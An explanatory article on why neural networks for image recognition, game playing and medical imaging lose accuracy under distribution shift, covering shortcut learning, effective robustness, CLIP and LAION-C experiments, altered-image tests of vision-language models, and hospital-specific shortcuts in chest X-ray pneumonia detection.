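# Brittleness of Learned Representations in Perception and Decision-Making, Compared with Human Generality

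## What a learned representation is and how its brittleness is measured

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Most systems that now recognise objects, transcribe speech, play video games or steer robot arms are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets. Such a system can match or beat people on material that resembles its training examples, then lose much of its accuracy when the material changes in a way that people hardly notice. Researchers call this brittleness, meaning a large loss of performance under a change that leaves the task the same, or as easy, for a person.

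The problem is older than today's networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier names for parts of it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The latter is named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture.

### From pixels to an answer

A learned representation is the internal encoding of an input that a network acquires in training and on which it bases its answers or actions. A digital picture, for example, enters a network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. After a few dozen layers, the picture has become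 a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, which is its learned representation. Every layer produces an encoding, but the late ones matter most for the answer. A final step uses the list to compute a score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

Training fits both steps at once, starting from random weights. The procedure runs a labelled example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this millions of times. Because these changes reach every layer, the encoding ends up holding whatever helped to lower the error on the training examples. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, counts a representation as good if it is useful as input to a predictor. That standard does not require the encoding to keep what a person would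 keep.

The same approach applies to sound. Zhong, Wang and Dong (2016), in *An Overview on Data Representation Learning*, treat image classification, object detection and speech recognition as applications of one set of methods. A speech recogniser typically cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of each frequency in every slice, encodes the slices layer by layer and outputs letters or pieces of words.

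When a system plays a game or controls a robot, its output is an action. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Often the system observes only part of the state, such as the current screen. Many policies are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward replaces the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Here too, the representation of a game frame holds what helped to earn reward in the frames seen during training.

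An encoding can be useful beyond the task that produced it. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how researchers fed the intermediate outputs of a network trained to classify objects to models for other tasks. This is an example of transfer, the use of what a system learned in one setting to perform in another. Developers of general models also hope for transfer, and they train these models on very broad data, such as a large part of the pictures and text on the web, rather than building them for one task.

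### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

Every set of examples comes from a source, such as a particular hospital, set of cameras or group of speakers, that produces some kinds of example often and others rarely. Statisticians describe such a source with a probability distribution. Researchers usually test a network by shuffling all the examples from one source, training the network on most of them and scoring it on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because the new examples come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a source or condition absent from the training data.

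Wildlife cameras make the difference easy to see because each fixed camera photographs the same background for months. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained models on pictures taken on even days at ten camera locations. The in-distribution test used pictures taken on odd days at the same locations. The OOD test used pictures from nine other locations in the same region, so the animals stayed broadly the same while the surroundings changed.

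A distribution shift is any difference between the data or situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, separates changes in the inputs from the arrival of new classes. Failing on a new class is not brittleness, since a network with no label for "okapi" has no way to identify one. The relevant shifts are those in which inputs look or sound different while the right answer to each input stays the same. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes these as shifts in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, where X is the input and Y the label. A shift may also change only the proportions of different groups in the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sets for such shifts, distinguishes tests on unseen sources from tests on groups that the training data contained in different proportions.

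More can change for a policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components: the starting situation, how the system observes the world, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and the reward. A policy that still works when the colours on the screen change may fail when the ball starts somewhere else. Wibowo and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim robustness to state which change they tested.

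"Out of distribution" (OOD) is always relative to a particular training set. Blurred and noisy pictures were a proper OOD test for networks trained on clean photographs. But as Li and colleagues point out, collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur and noise, so a high score on such pictures may only show that a model has seen similar ones before. The problem is worse with commercial models because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. For these models, *OODBench* (2026) relies on indirect evidence and treats a drop in performance as a sign that the test data are out of distribution. That is reasonable, but the same drop cannot also be independent evidence that the model copes badly with unfamiliar data.

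What a test measures also depends on whether the system is trained on the new setting first. In a zero-shot test, it has had no training on examples from that setting. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same requirement to policies, which should work in unseen situations as soon as they are deployed. Retraining changes the weights using data from the new setting, and is called fine-tuning when it starts from an already trained model. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, states that the detector's good score on held-back pictures does not show that it will work at a new site, and that it will probably need fine-tuning for cameras with unfamiliar infrared characteristics. Retraining can repair a failure, which shows that a network of that kind can do the task.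 But the new setting is then part of the training distribution, so the later score is little evidence of how the system will perform in the next new setting.

### Measuring the drop

P is the training distribution, Q is the shifted one, and acc(P) and acc(Q) are the shares of correct answers on each. The absolute drop in accuracy is acc(P) − acc(Q), in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by acc(P).

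Suppose a classifier scores 90% on P and 72% on Q. The absolute drop is 18 points, and the relative drop is 18/90, or 20%. Its error rate nearly triples, from 10% to 28%. These figures leave different impressions, so it helps to know both accuracies. The accuracy of random guessing also matters. If there are only two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%, and the classifier has lost 18 points of its 40-point lead over guessing.

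Classical learning theory bounds a different quantity, the gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on fresh examples from P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a further term for the step from P to Q. It holds that low error on P never guarantees low error on Q unless some relation between P and Q is assumed.

The simple subtraction can overstate the effect of the shift, because the examples in Q may just be harder. Koh and colleagues describe software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Where farmers grow the wheat more densely, the heads are harder to pick out, and even a network trained on those fields would score lower. Koh and colleagues therefore keep the test set fixed and vary the training data. In the example above, suppose a second network of the same design, trained on a mixture of P and Q, scores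 82% on Q. Then only 10 of the 18 points come from the shift (82 − 72), and the other 8 reflect harder pictures. This split is approximate, because a network that must fit both sources may do a little worse on Q than one trained only on Q. Researchers often have too little data from Q to train on at all, so they use the plain difference.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In an invented example, a collection holds equal numbers of cow and camel pictures. In 95% of the cow pictures the animal stands on grass, and in 95% of the camel pictures it stands on sand. A classifier that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand scores 95% on an in-distribution test without using any information about the animal. If the backgrounds are reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same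 classifier scores 5%. If the backgrounds are assigned at random, it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

A second classifier responds to the animal's shape and is right 95% of the time whatever the background, so it scores 95% on all three tests. The two classifiers are indistinguishable on the in-distribution test alone, which is the main reason a high score on held-back examples is weak evidence about what a network has learned. Training may well produce the first classifier, since the background is often the easier feature to fit.

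Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules as nested sets. Some conceivable rules fit the training examples, some of those also work on new examples from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the source changes in ways that people consider harmless. Shortcut rules pass the in-distribution test but fail the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended solution" depends on the beholder. If someone had wanted a pasture detector, grass would have been the right feature. Grass is a shortcut here because the people who labelled the pictures meant the animal, and the labels did not specify that.

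A drop alone does not prove that a shortcut caused it. The new pictures may be harder, or the encoding may have lost a detail that they require. To show that a shortcut is the cause, an experimenter has to change only the suspected feature, as in the test with reversed backgrounds.

### Three widths of generality

"Generality" can have a narrow or a broad meaning. In the narrowest sense, it means success on new examples of the same task, such as another photograph from the same cameras or another level of the same game. A broader sense is success under changed conditions within one domain, such as recognising a cow in a charcoal drawing, understanding a familiar word in an unfamiliar accent, or playing a known video game with the colours swapped. The broadest sense is success in other domains, as when someone who has learned one game does well at a different game or at something that is not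 a game.

These correspond loosely to a scale in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His "local generalization" covers new points from a known distribution. "Broad generalization" covers a whole category of tasks and environments, including situations the designers did not foresee. One of his examples is a household robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. "Extreme generalization" covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Recognizing a cow in a charcoal drawing requires less generalization than making coffee in any kitchen, so changed conditions within one domain sit between his local and broad levels. Chollet also argues that evaluations must consider what the developers knew. If they expected drawings and added some to the training data, success on drawings reflects their foresight and is weaker evidence that the system itself can generalize.

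The claim under examination is that, at the middle width, people easily handle changed conditions within a domain and learned systems often do not. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) argues strongly that people excel at learning from a few examples and at coping with noise and shifts, partly because they have common-sense expectations about the physical world and about behaviour. It says that statistical systems, which rely on correlations, struggle outside their training distribution. The claims about people and about learned systems are both empirical. People have limits too, and a model trained on enough kinds of material may encounter few unfamiliar conditions.

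### What a good test must hold fixed

A failure on altered input counts against a system only if the input still contains the information needed to answer correctly. Testing a photograph-trained network on white noise is technically an OOD test, but as Geirhos and colleagues observe, there is no right answer. Koh and colleagues likewise require that a shift be possible to solve, since no model can cope with arbitrary shifts. A black-and-white photograph is enough to tell a cow from a camel, but not a red cow from a brown one. Tests of policies can easily break this requirement by accident. If coins that used to add points now subtract them, and nothing on the screen or in the instructions reveals the change, a person would also keep collecting them, at least for a while.

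The task must also stay about as easy for people, or the drop in performance measures difficulty rather than brittleness. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn this into a rule for safety engineering: an image change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the system's either. They measure how much each change degrades a picture to the eye, on a scale that starts at zero for changes nobody can see. Experiments with human participants then establish how far up the scale people still perform normally. Within that range, the system's accuracy must not fall, and its answers must stay the same as on the original pictures. A system can meet the first requirement and fail the second. If a change makes it wrong about ten pictures it used to get right, and right about ten others it used to get wrong, its accuracy is unchanged but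 twenty of its answers are different.

In the earlier calculation, the classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If people's accuracy on the same pictures falls only from 95% to 93%, the classifier is brittle. If theirs falls from 95% to 77%, also 18 points, the pictures have simply become hard to make out. Distinguishing these cases requires a human baseline, which is the performance of people on the same test. Their practice and time limits should be stated, because a half-second glimpse and an unhurried look are different tests. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) provides a checklist for such comparisons, because unequal conditions can produce a gap that has little to do with perception.

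Even careful work is biased toward shifts that models handle badly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend OOD tests on which most current models struggle, and Koh and colleagues included in their collection only shifts that caused large drops in performance, leaving out real shifts that did not. This is sensible for people trying to build better systems, who learn little from a test that every model passes. But a collection chosen this way cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary change of camera, hospital or speaker does serious harm.

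## Recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures

Researchers have studied brittleness most closely in object recognition, the task of naming the main thing in a picture. For years the standard dataset was ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and school buses. Networks trained on it do well on ImageNet photographs kept out of training, but worse, and often much worse, on pictures from other sources.

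### History: new photographs, corrupted photographs and texture

Networks trained only on ImageNet scored lower on two test sets introduced in 2019. Recht and colleagues made the first, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Li and colleagues note that, in theory, it should not have differed from the original test set at all. Barbu and colleagues built the second, ObjectNet, to vary what ordinary photographs tend to keep constant. It shows household objects lying on their sides, in odd rooms and facing away from the camera. Networks lost far more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2.

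Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by damaging the original ImageNet test photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as pixelation, each at five strengths. ImageNet-Sketch instead consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and sculptures.

An experiment from the same year gave a partial explanation. Geirhos and colleagues used an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface texture of another. In their best-known example, a cat's outline is filled with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People mostly categorised such pictures by shape, while ImageNet networks mostly categorised them by texture.

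A cue-conflict test shows a network an image that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It measures whether the network favours shape or texture, not its accuracy, because such an image has no correct label. This preference matters because sketches and many paintings keep an object's shape and discard its texture, leaving a network that relies on texture with little information for recognising a cow drawn in charcoal. Geirhos and his co-authors, who used this test, also trained networks on pictures repainted so that texture no longer predicted the label. Those networks relied more on shape and performed better under several kinds of image corruption.

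### Effective robustness

Comparing networks on such tests has a complication. A network that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unusual ones too, so a higher score on sketches may reflect nothing more than general improvement. Taori and colleagues (2020) separated the two with a measure called effective robustness, which is the accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that the standard test predicts:

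effective robustness = acc(Q) − β(acc(P))

Here P is the standard test, Q is the shifted test, and β is a trend line. To find β, researchers plot accuracy on one test against accuracy on the other for many reference networks, usually ones trained on ImageNet alone, and fit a line through the points.

Suppose the fitted line is β(x) = 1.2x − 45, with accuracies in per cent. A reference network that scores 70% on the standard test should score about 39% on the shifted one, and a network that scores 80% should score about 51%. A new network, A, scores 85% on the standard test and 57% on the shifted one. The line predicts 1.2 × 85 − 45 = 57, so A's effective robustness is zero, although it beats both reference networks on the shifted test. Network B scores 75% on the standard test and 62% on the shifted one. The line predicts 45%, so B's effective robustness is 17 points. Something about B helps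 with the shift in particular, but the measure does not show what. Its value also depends on which networks were used to fit the line.

### CLIP and the pictures it was trained on

The model furthest above the line was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP has two networks, one that encodes pictures and one that encodes text, each as a list of numbers. Training moves the encodings of a matching picture and caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a new picture, a user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" for every category and picks the phrase whose encoding is closest to the picture's. Used zero-shot in this way, CLIP did far better on sketches and paintings than ImageNet networks had.

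There were two plausible explanations for CLIP's success on sketches. The great variety of photographs on the web might have produced an encoding general enough to cover drawings as well. Or the web collection might have contained plenty of drawings, in which case sketches were never out of distribution for CLIP. Fang and colleagues (2022) had already shown that the advantage came from the training pictures, and that the captions, the training objective and the size of the collection played little part. A later study removed training pictures that closely resembled test pictures, and CLIP still did well. That seemed to favour the first explanation, although removing near-copies of particular sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data.

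Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole style. They cut LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, to about 200 million pictures by discarding near-duplicates. They then labelled 19,000 random pictures from it by hand, along with 12,000 from existing test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged by texture, counting pictures with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. Collages, pictures of text and other mixed cases were labelled ambiguous.

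They trained a classifier on 13,000 of these labels to sort the remaining pictures. They set its threshold so high that 98% of the validation pictures it accepted as natural were natural, though this also meant rejecting more than half of the genuine photographs. This produced LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million photographs. A second classifier, tuned in the same way, picked out 16 million renditions. The team also used both classifiers to clean the test sets. In several of these, at least 5% of the pictures were in the wrong style.

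They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size and tested them on the cleaned test sets.

| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

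CLIP trained without renditions scored 21.8 points lower on renditions than CLIP trained on the random sample, a relative drop of 55%, and slightly higher on photographs. An estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample, roughly 4.5 to 8 million pictures, were renditions, and these seem to account for most of the difference. But the sample also held many ambiguous pictures, so this comparison alone cannot confirm that the renditions were responsible. The third row provides stronger evidence, because the experimenters changed only the 13 million pictures they swapped in, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled.

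The classifier probably missed a few drawings, which remained in LAION-Natural. They would have helped the photographs-only model, so the true gap may be a little larger than the measured one.

Training on a broad set of photographs helped CLIP considerably with new photographs, but only a little with drawings. Its score of 17.81% on drawings was still far above guessing, given hundreds of categories, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given score. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of real photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as those trained on the full web collection.

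Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only one fairly small version of CLIP, and their largest training set held 57 million pictures, compared with billions for some later models. They extrapolate, reasonably, that the result should hold at greater scale, because the ratio between the two models' accuracies on renditions barely changed from 4 million pictures to 57 million. They also did not test people. Common experience suggests that people recognise sketches easily, but the size of the human advantage on these test sets is unknown.

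The range of training examples can matter even for differences smaller than that between a photograph and a drawing. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered 3D models of 54 kinds of object against photographic backgrounds and changed one property at a time. They kept CLIP's encoding fixed and trained only a final classifying step, on objects mostly in their usual position. The resulting classifier was 72.2% accurate on new objects shown in the usual way. Accuracy fell by 42.4 percentage points when the objects were rotated, 25.4 with new backgrounds and 19.8 with new sizes, but only 2.7 when the colour of the light changed.

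Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights raised its accuracy on objects in their usual views to 81.9% and widened the drop in accuracy from rotation to 50.8 points. Ibrahim and colleagues count the wider gap as a loss of robustness, but accuracy on rotated objects barely changed, from about 30% before fine-tuning to 31% after. The gap widened because accuracy on the usual views improved much more.

They also varied the position of objects in some categories during training and kept the others in the usual position. The variation helped with very similar categories and hardly at all with the rest. A person who has seen chairs upside down can presumably recognise an upside-down kettle, but here too nobody tested people, and some of the rotated objects may be hard for anyone to recognise.

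### Distortions made to be new

If the web already contains most styles of picture, a fair test of today's models needs pictures that it does not contain. That was the purpose of LAION-C, the 2025 test set by Li and colleagues. They invented six distortions and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet test photographs in 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small unrelated picture of similar colour.
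- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other photographs.

The study compared 58 models with 19 students, who took the same kind of test in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised only on clean pictures and on distortions that were not in the test. They earned a small bonus for high scores. Each student saw 600 test pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials.

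The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%. The last two columns are for the same model before and after fine-tuning on the distortions. The model, ViT-H, is a large vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
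| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best person still leads on Mosaic and is level with the best model on Glitched. The best model leads on the other four, by 35 points or more on two of them. Averaged over all six, the strongest single model scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores and 47.0% for the average ones. A ResNet-50, the kind of ImageNet network used in much of the earlier research, scored 19.9%. Two general models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, a little above the average person. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift,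 since a few years earlier people had beaten every model on distorted pictures by a wide margin.

The comparison favours the models somewhat more than it appears to. Each student saw two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six students, while the "best model" is the best of dozens. The students might also have done better with a longer look.

The Stickers and Geometric Shapes results raise another doubt. At the highest strength, these distortions hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models answer partly from visible bits of background, such as sky around a bird. This shortcut would work here only because the test keeps each object on its original background.

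The fine-tuning experiment tested only whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified. Li and colleagues distorted more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs in the same six ways and trained ViT-H further on them. Its accuracy rose on every distortion, to well above the best person's, and stayed at about 99% on undistorted pictures. The distorted pictures therefore did contain enough information, although the model probably used cues that no person would. As with any retraining, the higher scores are little evidence of how well the model would handle a seventh distortion. Even after this training, its accuracy on the strongest form of Mosaic was only 47.7%.

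### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on entirely different pictures. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far their mistakes coincide beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share that would result if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies a and b, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

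If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they share 8 of their 20 errors, both are wrong on 8 pictures and both are right on 68, so the observed agreement is 0.76 and κ = 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. Their equal accuracy scores do not show that the model fails on 12 pictures the person recognises, which is just the kind of failure that brittleness describes, or that it recognises 12 pictures the person does not.

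On LAION-C, κ between models and people reached little more than 0.4, about the range that earlier work had found for older networks. Accuracy had risen a great deal, but the models' mistakes had not become more like people's. A κ of 0.4 is hard to interpret alone because people also disagree with each other. LAION-C can't be used to measure that disagreement because each student saw different pictures, leaving only one human answer per picture.

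In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) supply the missing comparison, using people's answers to an older set of distorted pictures. They sorted the conditions by how far human accuracy fell below its normal level and excluded those in which people were only guessing. No model's answers matched people's nearly as closely as people's answers matched one another's. Models trained on pictures together with text, including CLIP, came closest under both moderate and severe distortion. Vision transformers were often more accurate than older designs on clear pictures, but their mistakes under moderate distortion resembled people's the least. Only four people answered under each condition, but the gap between models and people appeared across most kinds of distortion.

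### How both results can hold

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that generalising to a new style of picture remains an unsolved problem, while Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or exceed people on pictures unlike any they were trained on. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel co-wrote both papers, and the conclusions are easier to reconcile than they sound.

The studies asked different questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what causes good performance by removing one style from the training data, keeping the model's design and the size of the training set fixed, and measuring how much performance fell. Li and colleagues measured how well finished models performed, many of them much larger and trained on everything available. A model can score well because its training data covered so much, yet still do badly on anything that data left out.

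Sketches and the LAION-C distortions also change images in different ways. People recognise sketches easily, so a model that fails on them is brittle. The LAION-C distortions are hard for everyone, and cut the average person's accuracy to 47%. To beat people on them, a model has to extract more information from a damaged photograph, which large models do well. Recognising a sketch requires linking a few charcoal lines to an animal the model has seen only in photographs, so beating people on LAION-C gives little reason to expect a model to succeed on sketches.

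The novelty of the LAION-C distortions is also open to question. Li and colleagues found that the web collection is closer to ImageNet-C than to LAION-C, and they point out that models perform worse on LAION-C. As explained earlier, however, failure is weak evidence of novelty. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, though they are rare, so some of the models may have been trained on images with similar distortions. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that even a modest share of such images in the training data would improve performance considerably.

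On the evidence so far, the safest way to predict a model's performance on an unfamiliar kind of picture is by how many pictures of that kind its training data included.

### An extra leg or an extra stripe

General models that answer questions about pictures have been trained on almost every style, so researchers have looked for a different weakness by altering one detail of a familiar subject. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had an image generator add a leg to 91 animals, giving three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also used it to alter car and shoe logos, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to change flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and to draw grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. People checked every generated picture and threw out the unclear ones. The questions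 were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

The five models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On the unaltered pictures all five answered every question correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%:

- 2.12% on animal legs
- 6.13% on logos, with 17.57% on shoes and 0.44% on cars, where the badge is small
- 9.25% on flags
- 26.25% on chess pieces
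- 2.26% on the rows and columns of game boards
- 50.87% on optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%
- 22.44% on the odd cell in a grid

About three-quarters of all answers would have been right for the familiar version. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did similarly badly. People given two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly. Across the test, their scores under time limits ranged from about 45% to 96%.

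This is close to a clean test of whether models rely on shortcuts. In ordinary pictures, a model can answer "four" by recognising a dog, without counting its legs. In the altered pictures, the legs are still in plain view, but recognising the animal no longer gives the right number. Removing the background, which makes the familiar subject less obvious, raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Asking the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, hardly helped.

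The failure also seems to arise late in the system. Vo and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of the vision encoders used in such models, and it recovered the number of legs 95.26% of the time. The encoding therefore contained the leg count, but the part of the system that turns the encoding into words mostly did not use it. The probe shows only that the information was available, because a classifier trained to count legs has an advantage over a model that must also determine what is relevant in a picture.

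Altered pictures are hard to make, partly because image generators also tend to draw objects in their usual form. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 generated pictures with a changed count passed review, although some were rejected only because they were ambiguous or poor. *CounterCount* (2026) therefore uses pairs of pictures that share viewpoint, background and lighting and differ only in one small edit, such as a second tail on a cat. A lower score on the altered picture is then unlikely to result from worse image quality.

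*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) covers clothing, industrial objects and medical images as well as counting. When models answered wrongly about altered pictures, they again tended to give the familiar answer. Showing them the original next to the altered version often improved accuracy but did not reliably prevent this error.

Newer models do much better on the test by Vo and colleagues, though they are still far from the perfect scores that the 2025 models achieved on unaltered pictures. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran several 2026 models on 128 of the test's questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, GPT-6 Luna 50.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, 74.7%. An earlier model from the same family, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 41.9%. The comparison with 17.05% is rough, because the 128 questions may have a different mix of easy and hard subjects. The original pictures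 have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them or on similar ones. Neither of the two commercial models is its maker's strongest, and it is not known how the 2026 flagships would score.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to raise the score. They used Qwen3.8-27B to generate additions to its own instructions and kept two that helped, an enlarged view of the picture and a step-by-step procedure for counting. They then changed the model's weights so that it behaved as if it had been given both, and its score rose to 91.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same development questions reached 76.3%, barely above the starting score.

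Those development questions came from the same benchmark, with different pictures, so 91.1% is close to an in-distribution result. HallusionBench is a better test of transfer because it is a separate benchmark that includes hand-edited pictures and was not used to develop the changes. The altered model scored 81.3% on it, up from 74.2%.

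## Reading medical scans from another hospital

Hospitals use scanners from different makers, position patients differently and process the images with different software. In many X-ray rooms, staff also place a small metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right. These differences all change the pixel values a network receives, even though a diseased lung looks the same to a radiologist. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system trained elsewhere therefore exposes it to a distribution shift from the first day.

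### History: pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They further trained a network already trained on ImageNet to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

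They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The network gives every X-ray a score, and a hospital must choose a cut-off above which it flags a patient as ill. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients correctly flagged against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, for each possible cut-off. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

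| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each column shows the networks' scores on the same images. On NIH images, the network trained at Mount Sinai scored 3.3 points (hundredths of AUC) below the one trained at NIH. On Mount Sinai images, the network trained at NIH scored 10.7 points below the one trained at Mount Sinai.

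The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 in the pooled test. Its AUC was much lower within each hospital, where it did no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled result was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

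A network can use such a rule only if it can identify an image's source. The researchers trained another network to name the hospital system, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal letters helped, but the network didn't depend on them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

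### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B each X-ray 100 patients, and 36 of A's patients have pneumonia, compared with 4 of B's. At both hospitals, a certain shadow on the lung appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

A rule that uses only the patient's hospital, giving everyone at A the same high score and everyone at B the same low one, does well on the pooled patients, with an AUC of 0.75. Of the 40 ill patients, 90% are at A, and of the 160 healthy patients, 60% are at B. The chance that a random ill patient is at A and a random healthy one is at B is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The chance that both are at the same hospital, and so have the same score, is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

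Training rewards a network for combining the shadow with information about which hospital the scan came from. At A, 63% of patients with the shadow have pneumonia, as do 22% of those without it. At B the figures are 11% and 2%. A network that minimises its errors will learn these four probabilities, so it will rate a patient at A without the shadow as more likely to have pneumonia than a patient at B with it, which is correct for these two hospitals.

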